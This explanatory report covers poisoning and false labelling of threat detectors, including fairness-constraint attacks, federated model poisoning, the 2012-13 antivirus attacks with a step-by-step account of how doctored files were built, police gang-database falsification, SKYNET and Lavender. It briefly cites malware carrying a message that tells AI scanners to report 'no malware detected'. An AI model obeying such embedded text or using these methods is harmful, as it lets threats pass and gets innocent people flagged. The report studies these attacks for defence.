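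Their experiments also covered only equalised odds. A limit on the statistical parity difference would work differently, because it ignores the labels. If someone falsely labelled harmless members of group B as threats, the detector would still have to flag both groups at similar rates. That could hold down false alarms in group B, or spread them to group A. The limit would also force the detector to flag both groups at similar rates when one contained more threats.

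Not all attacks on fair learning methods follow Chang and colleagues' approach. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) presents a framework for damaging accuracy, fairness or both, though none of its three attacks targets specific people. In a study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the attack changes people's recorded group instead of the "threat" label. A fairness constraint that relied on those records could equalise results between the wrong sets of people.

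### Measuring the gap without enforcing it

Fairness measures can reveal attacks that overall accuracy hides. Chan and Tong expect their attack to go unnoticed only if nobody monitors the affected group, and they recommend active monitoring. Measuring a gap between groups doesn't give any record extra weight in training, so it avoids the risk that Chang and colleagues found.

Chang and colleagues' results support this. When they trained a model without fairness constraints on the poisoned COMPAS data, its equalised odds gap on those same data was 54 points, compared with 30 points when they had added the same number of records at random. A developer who knew what gap to expect could have noticed the increase and inspected the new records before applying any constraint.

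The check is much less useful if the operator measures only the final, constrained model on its training data. A model with its gap limited to 1 point would look almost perfectly fair on that data, even though its gap on new people was 37 points. The operator needs separate records with trustworthy labels and accurate group membership.

False labels in the test records can mislead even a careful operator. Suppose the test data in the invented example wrongly label the 190 newly flagged members of group B as threats. The detector would then seem to catch 199 of group B's 200 threats, or 99.5%, with a false-alarm rate of only 1.2%. The equalised odds difference would fall from 19 points to 9.5, and the remaining gap would look like unusually good detection in group B. The statistical parity difference would still be 18.8 points, because it depends only on whom the detector flags. It is therefore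 a useful warning when the labels are in doubt, although it cannot show whether the extra alerts are wrong.

### Training shared across many devices

Measuring the gap is harder in federated learning, where many devices or organisations train one model without pooling their records. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated copy to a server, which combines them. The server has no access to the participants' records, so it needs its own test data to compare groups.

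Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, simulated a malicious participant who trains an unfair copy of the shared model. The attacker rewards the copy for widening the gap between groups on fairness measures such as statistical parity and equalised odds. One such participant increased the shared model's bias by up to 90% while the model kept its accuracy. The attack worked even when all the participants had similar data. Strictly speaking, this is model poisoning, because the attacker sends a manipulated model and doesn't have to alter any training records.

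Kasyap and colleagues tested the attack against model-combining methods designed to resist malicious participants or keep results fair. *Fairis* (2026), which proposes another such method, notes that the attack got past an existing one, FairFed. It also describes an earlier attack, EAB-FL, which hides the bias in parts of the model that contribute little to its ordinary results.

*Fairis* describes the 90% as an increase in disparity at the attack's strongest setting. If that is a relative increase, a 10-point gap would become 19 points. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the model falsely flagged more people in one group or flagged fewer people in the other.

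## Have real security products been poisoned?

Real security products have been poisoned, at least in the antivirus industry. In March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus software flagged harmless printer programs after someone fed the company doctored files, and Microsoft staff have described the attack. Several competitors reported similar attacks from the same period. There is less evidence for other kinds of product. A Google researcher has described attempts to corrupt the company's spam filter and misuse its reporting tools, but no case in which those attempts got a harmless person flagged.

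### How a false verdict spreads

In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file and asked Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company, to add a false detection for it. The magazine then uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 antivirus engines flagged it.

Kaspersky repeated the test on a larger scale for journalists visiting Moscow in January 2010. Its researchers made 20 harmless files, added fake detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, according to Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing*. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. ESET, a competitor that had flagged none of them, wrote in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several of those companies flagged only one or two. Kaspersky acknowledged that some detections probably came from overcautious rules rather than copying.

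The ten files without fake detections could help separate those explanations, because overcautious rules should have flagged some of them too. Kaspersky's post gives no result for them. However, a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (2015) quotes a 2012 forum message attributed to Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder. The message describes a joint test of the same design with the German magazine. According to it, nobody flagged the files without fake detections, and rivals copied even the names Kaspersky had given the fake threats. If the message is genuine and accurate, that would be strong evidence of copying.

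Antivirus companies had a commercial reason to copy each other's detections. Magazines ranked products by how many files they detected in collections of up to a million samples. The testers couldn't check that many, so they labeled many of the files according to who had supplied them and whether other scanners flagged them. If a harmless file got into the collection, a product that correctly ignored it lost marks. Kaspersky admitted that it also ran suspicious files through rivals' scanners, and that the results had sometimes influenced its own verdicts. In a joint post, Kalkuhl of Kaspersky and Harley of ESET called for tests with fewer, properly checked files.

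Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, ran a similar test around 2012 or earlier. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and said they were harmless. The laboratory replied that seven antivirus products flagged them. A week later, half of the products flagged them, although Dr.Web had never done so. The only evidence for this is Sharov's recollection. Since Dr.Web planted no false verdict, the first seven products must have made their own mistakes or copied one another, and the rest may have copied them.

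The companies disclosed these experiments themselves, and the test files were programs that no customer needed. The results show how easily one company's false verdict could spread to other companies, but not that anyone had used this to do harm.

### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, report that someone sent hundreds of doctored clean files to Microsoft's automated systems on 6 March 2013. The next day, the company's antivirus software wrongly identified three programs as malware: the installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a small file utility. The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took up to eight hours to correct it.

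Dennis Batchelder, who ran Microsoft's antimalware research, and his colleague Hong Jia explained the method to other antivirus companies that October. Their slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), describe roughly these steps:

1. The attacker took an ordinary program and inserted fragments of antivirus signatures, the byte patterns that engines look for. The fragments went into the part of the file that holds resources such as icons, so the program's own code stayed the same.
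2. The attacker uploaded the altered program to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.
3. Many antivirus companies passed the file on to one another and wrote signatures for it. Microsoft's system took it for disguised malware and wrote one automatically.
4. Microsoft's signature matched the program's clean code. The genuine program contained the same code, so Microsoft's software flagged that as well.

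A partner company copied a signature from Microsoft and raised a false alarm of its own. Attacks continued after March in a different form:

| | 6 March to 12 April 2013 | 29 April to at least October 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Files sent | About 300 altered clean programs | About 2,000 junk files |
| What Microsoft thought the attacker wanted | Weaknesses in its automated system | Weaknesses in its signatures |
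| Outcome | False alarms on genuine programs | One near miss |

The near miss involved a type of signature that identified files by a short checksum, a number calculated from their contents. One junk file had the same checksum as a harmless program called VisualBoyAdvance, so a signature for the junk file would also have matched the program. Two of the doctored files reached the August test collection of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products, so companies could have earned credit for flagging worthless files.

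Microsoft's account is good evidence of an attack, but not of what the attacker intended. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the attacker was still looking for weaknesses, so the false alarms on printer software could have been a side effect. They described an attack on one chosen program as a future danger. When they searched the previous three months for signs of such an attack, they found six suspicious events, none of them conclusive.

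Kaspersky reported an earlier attack on its own products, which wrongly flagged the Steam gaming program, Mail.ru's game centre and the QQ chat program in November 2012. In a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, Eugene Kaspersky said that over several months his company had received several dozen slightly altered copies of these programs and stored them as malware. When the programs' owners released updates, Kaspersky's system found very similar files in its malware database and judged the updates malicious.

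Two other companies also described doctored files. AVG's former chief technology officer, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, said the files arrived in waves, usually four a year, for about four years until early 2013. Avast found altered network drivers in several language versions. Its chief operating officer, Ondrej Vlcek, suspected skilled malware writers who "wanted to have some fun" at the industry's expense. Competitors are unlikely to have invented such similar accounts separately, although any company has a reason to blame an outsider for its own false alarms.

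### The accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of being behind some of the attacks. According to the story, republished by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, researchers spent weeks or months at a time studying competitors' products to learn how to make them flag good files. They then inserted bad code into common software and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal. The former employees said that the attacks continued on and off for more than ten years, peaking between 2009 and 2013, and that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of them himself. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets.

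Kaspersky denied all the allegations, and none of the three companies confirmed them. Batchelder declined to discuss any role Kaspersky might have played, Vlcek did not respond, and AVG's chief strategy officer declined to comment. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and its sources would not describe any specific attack in detail.

Others in the industry had doubts. Liam O'Murchu of Symantec said his company had investigated the attacks and had some suspects, but Kaspersky was not among them, according to SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky Denies Faking Malware to Hurt Competitors*. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin, a trade publication that also tests antivirus products, thought a company would gain little by doing this, because damaging a rival's reputation would require making the rival flag something as important as a part of Windows. His argument is reasonable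 if the motive was profit, but weaker if it was revenge on copycats, the motive the former employees emphasised.

Kaspersky's openness about the 2010 test does not show whether it ran the alleged campaign. In the test, it put false verdicts on useless files under its own name, while the alleged campaign used doctored copies of popular programs sent anonymously. In 2015 the company called the 2010 test a "one-time experiment", although by its own earlier account it had also helped with the magazine's test the year before. The August story relied on two anonymous witnesses. Another news report, published by 1 September 2015, cited an email in which Kaspersky threatened to "rub out" a rival, according to the headline listed by KrebsOnSecurity. Such a threat would fit the alleged motive, but would not by itself show that the company doctored any files.

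### Were these products learning?

Some of these products were not poisoned in any useful sense. When a company copies a wrong verdict on one file, it adds an entry to a list, and the mistake affects only that file. A poisoned classifier would also misjudge files that the attacker never submitted.

The attacks of 2012 and 2013 come closer to poisoning. Microsoft's system combined its own analysis of a file with other companies' verdicts and the file's reputation to label it, then generated the best-fitting signature. It therefore wrote a rule from labelled examples, like the automatic worm detectors that researchers had attacked in 2006, and the rule caught genuine programs. Kaspersky compared files with stored malware, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier would. Neither company described retraining a statistical model on the doctored files, so these cases are better evidence about the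 source of the labels than about detectors trained on those labels.

Hawes said in 2015 that false alarms had become less likely to spread from one product to another. That year VirusTotal began asking major software makers for information about their files, so that it could tag the files as coming from a trusted source and antivirus companies could ignore mistaken verdicts. That helps large software makers more than a lone programmer whose work nobody has listed. The "defamation" study showed on the live service in 2026 that altered copies still get false verdicts.

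### Suspected poisoning of VirusTotal

In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had uploaded many samples to a virus-sharing service within a short time. The samples had the same compilation time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used a program called metame to produce variants of a single original. Some of the variants did not run, but antivirus products still classified them as the same ransomware.

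MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this incident as "VirusTotal Poisoning". The label was wrong for any variant that couldn't run, and a detector trained on enough such variants might have learned a misleading picture of the ransomware. But the ATLAS entry identifies no such detector and reports no false alarms. The intent to poison training data is inferred from the pattern of uploads, and the uploader could instead have been testing whether the variants escaped detection. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, also lists the case, but it credits the same McAfee team and so adds no independent confirmation.

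MITRE also lists a 2020 incident at Clearview AI, whose face recognition tool police use to identify people. An outside researcher found that anyone could register for access to a private repository of the company's code, which contained passwords for the live system and keys to storage holding about 70,000 video samples. MITRE warned that someone with access to the training data could make the system misidentify people, but did not suggest that anyone had altered anything.

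### Gmail and organised false reports

Attackers can easily tamper with the training data of spam filters that learn from users' reports. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammers regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. He did not say whether any of them worked. The attackers wanted Gmail to let spam through, so success would, if anything, have reduced false alarms.

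The same button could cause false alarms if a group reported a competitor's newsletters as spam. Bursztein says Google has seen people use reports and ratings this way to harm competitors or take revenge, and he reproduces a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. His most specific example involves app ratings, not threat labels. In 2017, users of the web forum 4chan tried to push down CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores by leaving thousands of one-star ratings, which hurt its ranking.

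Bursztein also describes attackers giving legitimate content large numbers of fake likes, sometimes to hide which content they were really promoting and sometimes to make Google punish its owner. The fake likes were false evidence against an innocent owner, much like the forged intrusions that Barreno and colleagues imagined in 2010. Bursztein mentions "countless cases" but doesn't say how many owners Google wrongly penalised.

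Mass reporting counts as poisoning if the company uses the reports as training labels, in which case they may also affect similar accounts that nobody reported. If the company instead automatically suspends any account that receives enough reports, the attackers have exploited a rule and no classifier has learned anything. Bursztein discusses both uses but does not say which his examples involved.

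### Recent incidents

None of thirteen cases that MITRE added to its catalogue between December 2025 and March 2026 involved false alarms caused by poisoned training data. Most concern AI assistants that can run commands or read private data. The word "poisoned" appears in some of them, where it refers to malicious add-ons or hidden instructions. In the case closest to threat detection, from June 2025, the security company Check Point found experimental malware containing a message that told AI scanners to report "no malware detected". This attempt to evade detection failed on the models Check Point tried.

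The security company Trend Micro says another case it submitted to MITRE is based on a real data-poisoning attack on an AI model hosted in the cloud. It presents the case as an example of attacks on the infrastructure that holds AI models, which could in principle include threat detectors.

### A short list and what it may leave out

Companies that run these systems take poisoning seriously. In a post about a model in its spam filter, Kaspersky judged poisoning far more dangerous than evasion, because outsiders can't interact with that model directly but might influence its training data. Bursztein advised designers to assume that people will use any feedback system to attack legitimate users. Batchelder and Jia urged the industry to act before a "catastrophe". These warnings come from people with inside knowledge, but security companies also benefit when customers worry about attacks. The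 clearest harm they have documented is a handful of false alarms on software in 2012 and 2013, and they have not documented any case of a person being falsely identified as a threat.

The true number of attacks is probably higher. Security executives told Reuters that antivirus products raise false alarms for many reasons, and that companies often fix a mistake after it has affected only a few customers, so nobody may ever look for an attacker. Companies that knew about an attack shared little with the public. Batchelder told his staff not to try to identify the culprit, because he cared more about fixing the weakness. The affected companies discussed the incidents at a private meeting in 2013, and most of the public detail about AVG and Avast comes from interviews two years later.

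Microsoft noticed the printer problem because many customers called to complain, and Batchelder still needed about six hours to figure out what had happened. If the attacker had chosen a program with 50 users, the company might have received one or two complaints and treated the false alarm as an ordinary mistake.

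## Have police and intelligence records been given false labels?

Police records have contained false labels, and in the best-documented case the police wrote them. In July 2024 Braxton Shaw, an officer in the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), pleaded no contest to six felony counts of filing a false report, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. Prosecutors had accused him and five colleagues of writing that people they stopped had admitted to being gang members, although video showed no such admission. The charges against the other five were dismissed. Some of the false entries reached CalGang, a database of suspected gang members that police across California could search. No public document shows that any of these entries was used to train a classifier or changed anyone's score.

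### The interview cards

All six officers belonged to the Metropolitan Division, a unit that works throughout the city to suppress crime. After a stop, they filled in a field interview card with the person's name, address and appearance. In 2018 the card also had spaces for a gang and a nickname.

Early in 2019 a woman in Van Nuys received a letter saying that the police had identified her son as a gang member. She complained at a nearby station, where a supervisor watched the body-camera video and found the officer's account inaccurate. Internal investigators then compared other cards with video, and more than 20 officers came under investigation.

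In July 2020 the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office announced 59 counts against the first three officers in *Three LAPD Officers Charged With Conspiracy, Falsifying Information* (2020). Each faced one count of conspiracy to obstruct justice and several counts of filing false reports and preparing false evidence. That October the office announced charges against three more in *Additional LAPD Officers Charged With Falsifying Information* (2020).

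| Officer | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Braxton Shaw | 43 false cards | No-contest plea to six counts, July 2024 |
| Michael Coblentz | 7 false cards | Dismissal, April 2022 |
| Nicolas Martinez | 2 false cards | Dismissal, April 2022 |
| Rene Braga | One stop, two counts | Dismissal, February 2022 |
| Raul Uribe | One stop, one count | Dismissal, February 2022 |
| Julio Garcia | One stop, one count | Dismissal, February 2022 |

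A later appeal opinion lists a second count against Uribe. The Los Angeles Times' *3 LAPD officers charged with falsifying records* reports that prosecutors also alleged the first three officers had made up more than a dozen gang members. It is unclear whether the 52 cards cover these people.

The division had a reason to produce such cards. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's data-driven culture under scrutiny amid scandal over fake gang identifications* (2020) reported from an internal summary sheet that supervisors measured the division's officers every day in 16 categories, including interviews with gang members. The division had about 4% of the department's officers but produced more than 20% of its interview cards over 18 months. The department said the count was only one measure of productivity and did not excuse making things up.

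### What counted as an admission

An opinion by Justice Gregory Weingart of the California Court of Appeal, on Braga, Uribe and Garcia, gives the fullest account of how a card became a database entry. An officer gave the card to a watch commander, who passed any card with gang information to a specialist team. That team could enter a person in CalGang if at least two of eight criteria applied. One was admitting to being a gang member. Others were much easier to meet, such as spending time in a gang area or wearing gang clothing. A false admission could therefore be enough to get someone listed in a neighbourhood that police associated with a gang.

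In July 2018 Braga and his partner stopped a car in Watts because it had no number plates. One passenger wore a blue bandana, which he said covered staples in his head from a fall at work. Braga wrote that the man had admitted gang membership, was travelling with another gang member and was in a gang area, but the video contains no such admission. The man and a fellow passenger, who said he worked for a city programme for teenagers, later received letters saying they were in CalGang. Investigators never found a card for the second man.

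Braga testified that wearing a blue bandana in that place was itself an admission. He said he would have checked police databases and social media before finishing the card, and he denied intending to write anything false. The LAPD manual did not define an admission. A department guide that prepared officers for cross-examination said that some officers recorded only what a person had told them, while others marked an admission for anyone known to have admitted membership previously.

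This defence matters because an officer who honestly believed that a bandana counted as an admission was applying a bad definition, while one who knew that nobody had admitted anything was falsifying a record. Shaw's lawyer similarly argued that Shaw had relied on information from other officers and sources. A classifier trained on the cards could not distinguish these cases, because "S/A", for "self-admit", could stand for a spoken admission, an inference or an invention.

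Braga's partner, Bradley Nielson, testified that many officers copied information from CalGang onto new cards, so several cards could repeat one mistake. A false label would then look as though several officers had confirmed it, even before any software learned from its own alerts.

### How the cases ended

In February 2020 the state attorney general announced a review of the LAPD's CalGang entries. The department stopped adding names in June and withdrew from the database permanently on 10 July, "given the extent of the inaccurate information found, including instances of false information" (quoted in California Department of Justice, *System Integrity of the CalGang Database*, 2020). Three days later the state cut off all users' access to the LAPD's entries.

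California's ban on police using LAPD records in the CalGang database covered about a quarter of the records in a database of about 80,000 people, most of them Black or Latino men, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California bars police from using LAPD records in gang database* (2020). The state kept the records. A lawyer who had represented people listed in CalGang thought most other departments using it probably had the same problems as the LAPD. By the end of September 2020, CalGang had dropped to 45,336 records, which the California Department of Justice attributed largely to the loss of the LAPD's entries. Agencies in the Fresno area had also stopped using the database that year.

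In December 2020 a judge vacated the convictions in nine felony cases involving the accused officers and dismissed those cases, along with six misdemeanour cases. Shaw and Coblentz had worked on eight of the nine felony cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses 15 cases involving LAPD officers implicated in gang-framing scandal* (2020).

The prosecutions of the officers mostly failed. In February 2022 a judge found too little evidence to put Braga, Uribe and Garcia on trial, and later declared them factually innocent. Prosecutors cited evidence from that hearing when the case against Coblentz and Martinez ended two months later. In October 2023 the appeal court reversed the declaration of innocence because the three officers had not dispelled all suspicion about their intentions, but it left the dismissal in place. According to MyNewsLA, the court also agreed with the trial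 judge that there was "trickle-down responsibility", because the three officers had faced charges under a poorly drafted policy while their superiors escaped similar scrutiny.

Shaw is the only person convicted. The District Attorney's announcement, *Los Angeles Police Officer Braxton Shaw Pleads No Contest* (2024), repeats that he misidentified dozens of people and that some of the false information put people in the state database. His plea covers six reports he filed between March 2018 and February 2019. In September 2024 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation and 250 hours of community service, MyNewsLA reported, and he gave up his police certification.

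### Did the false cards raise anyone's LASER score?

While officers were writing these cards, the LAPD also ran Operation LASER, a programme that scored people. It began in 2011 and had spread to 16 of the city's 21 police areas by 2018. It aimed to find the people in each area most involved in violent and gun crime, whom the department called "chronic offenders". The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General described how it worked in *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

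Every day, analysts read arrest reports, investigation reports and interview cards, looking for violence or guns. They gave points to anyone they picked out for closer study, using these rules from 2017:

| Reason | Points |
|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 |
| Being on parole or probation | 5 |
| Each arrest for a violent crime in the past two years | 5 |
| Each incident involving a gun in the past two years | 5 |
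| Each "quality police contact" in the past two years | 1 |

The 12 people with the most points went on the area's list. Department staff said a "quality" contact meant an interview card that mentioned a gun in the underlying incident.

Interview cards therefore fed the scoring in general. A false gang label could have raised a person's score as much as an arrest for a violent crime, and the programme's documents gave no test for who counted as a gang member. The dates also overlap. The first of Shaw's six reports dates from March 2018, and the department suspended the scoring that August. Garcia was stopped in March 2018 in the Harbor area, which had used LASER since 2016.

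However, no published document links a falsified card to a score. The Inspector General's report does not mention falsified cards, and it names none of the 637 people in the database, so outsiders can't check the names against the cards. Analysts were supposed to begin with violence or guns, but Braga, Uribe and Garcia had made their stops over missing plates, tinted windows and jaywalking, so a false card from a stop like these might never have led to a score. But the areas did not follow the rules consistently. Of the eight the Inspector General visited, five accepted informal referrals from officers and two did not use the points at all.

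Even if a false card raised someone's LASER score, it would not have poisoned a classifier, because people chose the points and the programme did not learn them from past cases. People also wrote the criteria for the CalGang list. The LAPD's other forecasting tool, PredPol, used an algorithm to predict where crime would happen, but its data were the types, places and times of past crimes, with no information about individuals, so the gang label on a card had no obvious way into it.

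The review also found that 44% of the people with detailed scores had at most one arrest for a violent crime, which is evidence that the program selected people poorly, whatever the cause. The department shut LASER down after the review.

### "Dirty data" in other cities

Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, looked for similar problems across the United States. They studied 13 cities and counties that had developed or used crime forecasting while official investigations or court-supervised settlements documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, records from the period of misconduct had been available to train or inform the forecasting system. In the other four, the evidence was inconclusive.

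Showing that bad records were available to a system does not prove that the system used them. The researchers had to infer contamination from public documents and did not inspect any trained models. They acknowledge that secrecy about the systems often made it hard to trace bad records into a particular one. Their strongest example is Chicago, where they conclude that such data went directly into the city's system. They argue that the risk was extremely high in New Orleans and in Maricopa County, Arizona, but the police there had disclosed too little to show what the systems had used.

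Their term "dirty data" covers both falsified records and accurate records of biased enforcement. Their examples would affect a classifier in different ways.

| Finding | Type of problem | Likely effect on a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore officers planted evidence and falsified reports | Falsified records | Innocent people labelled as offenders |
| New York officers planted drugs or falsified records to meet quotas | Falsified records | Innocent people labelled as offenders |
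| New York commanders persuaded victims not to file complaints | Suppressed records | Real crimes missing |
| New York and Chicago police made unlawful stops that fell disproportionately on minorities | Skewed enforcement | Some groups over-represented |
| Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences | Wrong category | Serious crime understated |

Only the first two put a false "threat" label directly on innocent people. Skewed stops can also increase false alarms, but indirectly and without anyone recording anything false. Suppressed and downgraded crimes tend to make a system miss danger. Los Angeles was not among the 13 places, and Richardson and colleagues found no confirmation that the misrecorded assaults had entered its forecasting system.

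Baltimore shows why a link between falsified police evidence and forecasting software needs separate proof. The city's police had falsified evidence on a large scale, but in June 2018 the department was still only expressing interest in buying a forecasting system. PredPol's site had a login page for the city, which suggested past or planned use, but there was no evidence of a final contract.

The study's main argument is that misconduct affects so much of a department's data that removing a few suspect categories won't fix it. PredPol, for example, said that it left out drug offences and traffic citations to keep officers' bias out of its predictions. Richardson and colleagues reply that officers also use discretion when they decide what to investigate and record as a crime. Jeffrey Brantingham, a researcher who helped develop PredPol, has argued that analysts should work to detect and correct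 bias in police data instead of rejecting the data outright. His approach requires an independent way to tell which records are wrong, such as the body-camera footage that the Los Angeles investigators used.

### SKYNET and the known couriers

CalGang contained tens of thousands of "threat" labels. If all 52 cards in the first Los Angeles case had become entries, they would have made up about one in 400 of the department's roughly 20,000 records. Intelligence agencies sometimes have only a handful of confirmed examples to learn from, in which case a single mistake can matter much more.

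The US National Security Agency (NSA) used a programme called SKYNET to look for al-Qaeda couriers in records of mobile phone use in Pakistan, based on patterns such as travel and SIM card swaps. The Intercept published NSA slides about it in 2015, and Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup analysed them for Ars Technica in 2016. They described a test with seven known couriers and 100,000 randomly chosen phone users. The program learned from six of the couriers and then looked for the seventh.

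One wrong label could matter if a developer gives the threat examples and the harmless ones equal total weight, a common way to stop a program from ignoring the rarer class. With P threat examples and N harmless ones, each threat example has a weight of 1/P and each harmless one has a weight of 1/N. A harmless person wrongly labelled a threat then counts as much as N/P people correctly labelled harmless.

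| | 6 threat examples | 6,000 threat examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless examples | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| One wrong label as a share of the threat examples | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Correct harmless examples it outweighs | about 16,700 | about 17 |

Suppose 500 of the harmless examples are people who often travel to meet militants for legitimate reasons, such as reporters and aid workers, and the program can distinguish them from everyone else. If one of the six "couriers" is really a reporter, that wrong label outweighs the 500 correct ones, and the program learns to flag the whole group. If there were 6,000 threat examples instead of six, the 500 correct labels would easily outweigh the wrong one. This example is an illustration, not a reconstruction of SKYNET, which used a random forest.

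Without the extra weight, one wrong label would have no more influence than any other record, but the program might then miss the real couriers. A wrong label can also distort the test, because flagging the mislabelled reporter would count as a success. With only seven couriers, each one accounts for 14 percentage points of the measured detection rate. But analysts can investigate everyone on such a short list, which would be impossible with CalGang.

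Nobody has shown that any of the seven labels was wrong. The best-known error was in the results, where one slide showed a very high score for Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and described him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he denied. He travelled to interview militants for his job, so his phone records could plausibly resemble a courier's without any error in the training data.

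The lowest false-alarm rate in the slides was 0.008%, at a setting that missed half the couriers. Grothoff and Porup wrote that the NSA analysed the records of 55 million people, so even that rate would flag about 4,400 innocent people. They warned that such errors might have led to deaths in drone strikes. The slides do not show that anyone died because of a SKYNET score.

### Who counted as a militant in Lavender's training data

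+972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian publication, reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham based the report on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, rated people in Gaza by how closely they matched, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people.

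One source, who had worked with the team that trained the program, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He argued that this made the program more likely to select civilians, because it learned to associate these workers' communication patterns with militants.

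If he was right, the labels were too broad but not necessarily falsified. The people may have held the jobs listed in the records, and the dispute is whether those jobs made them militants. The effect could still resemble a subpopulation attack, since civil defence workers probably contact one another and may have similar phone records.

An accuracy check can also miss errors caused by a loose definition. The sources said the army had checked a sample of Lavender's results and found them about 90% accurate. If the checkers used the same broad definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct result, and the true error rate for civilians would have been higher than 10%.

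The army rejected this account. It said it did not use an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database that helped analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If that description is accurate, Lavender had no learned rule that loose labels could distort. Outsiders cannot determine which account is right, because neither the training data nor the program is public, and the claim about civil defence workers comes from a single anonymous source.

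### Should insider falsification be called poisoning?

The argument for calling this poisoning is that an officer who writes "gang member" about someone who has denied it produces the same record as an attacker who flips a label. The officer may also be a more dangerous source of false data than an outsider, because other officers, prosecutors and courts trust the record. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police data, told the Los Angeles Times during the scandal that "any intentional distortions in data collection undermine the legitimacy of the system". On this view, the deliberate falsehood causes the harm, and it matters little whether the officer knew about machine learning.

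False cards written to meet a quota might also do more damage than the same number of random mistakes. Garcia testified that baggy clothing, a shaved head and a location near a gang boundary had made him suspicious. If officers tend to pick people who look alike and live in the same places, their false labels will fall mostly on one group, much as they would in an attack designed to harm that group.

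The argument against calling this data poisoning is that nothing suggests the Los Angeles officers were thinking about how software would later make decisions. Prosecutors accused them of falsifying records, apparently to impress their supervisors. An attacker chooses records for their effect on the classifier and may avoid harming other results. An officer trying to meet a quota does neither, so the success rates in poisoning experiments are a poor guide to the damage. Many defences also assume that an attacker controls only a small share of the data, but pressure to produce gang cards can affect a whole unit.

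The word "poisoning" can also shift responsibility, because it suggests that a culprit contaminated otherwise clean data. In Los Angeles, the department rewarded officers for gang cards and did not define "admitted". Better software security would not have changed either practice. The appeal court noted that those higher up had escaped similar scrutiny.

The narrower use is more helpful because it limits the word to cases where someone, including an insider, falsifies a record to make a classifier flag a person. The Los Angeles officers apparently had a different aim, and there is no evidence that their cards contaminated a classifier.

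### Has an outsider poisoned a police classifier?

There is no publicly known case of an outsider poisoning a police classifier to get innocent people flagged. Outsiders could have reached a police supplier's data through the exposed Clearview AI storage described earlier, but nobody has reported that anyone altered it.

An outsider might be able to add false records to police data without breaking into any system. The makers of HunchLab, a program that forecast where crime would occur, said that for minor offences they tended to use calls from the public, because those calls did not reflect officers' choices about enforcement. But anyone with a telephone can make a false call. Someone who repeatedly reported trouble outside a particular mosque or hostel could, in principle, cause such a program to send more patrols there. A few false calls might have little effect among a large city's records,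 and no experiment has tested how many it would take.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Richardson and colleagues found that police departments and software suppliers had made little or no effort to assess the problem of dirty data. In Los Angeles, the false entries were discovered because state law required the police to notify people they had listed, one mother complained, and a supervisor had video to check. A false telephone report leaves no such video, and residents get no notice when a forecasting program marks their street.

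## Do false labels grow when a system learns from its own alerts?

False labels can outlast the attack that planted them if a system's alerts influence what data it receives next. For example, if false calls to police raise a street's crime forecast, police may send extra patrols there, and the offences they record become data for the next forecast. Even if each record is accurate, together they mislead, because officers might have found just as much crime on other streets.

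*FairSense* (2025) notes that a short-lived rise in crime or an inaccurate prediction could start such a loop. The software would register a burst of false calls as a short-lived rise in crime. How long the effect lasts depends largely on how much of the new data comes from patrols.

### Five false records in an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, and each ball represents a past crime record, red for area A and black for area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. In the simplest version, a patrol is equally likely to find crime in either area and residents report no crimes.

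Suppose two areas, A and B, have 10 records each, and someone adds five false ones for A. A now has 15 of the 25 records, so it gets 60% of the patrols. The next record therefore has a 60% chance of coming from A, which brings A's expected total to 15.6 out of 26, still 60%. The same is true at every later step, so A's expected share stays at 60%.

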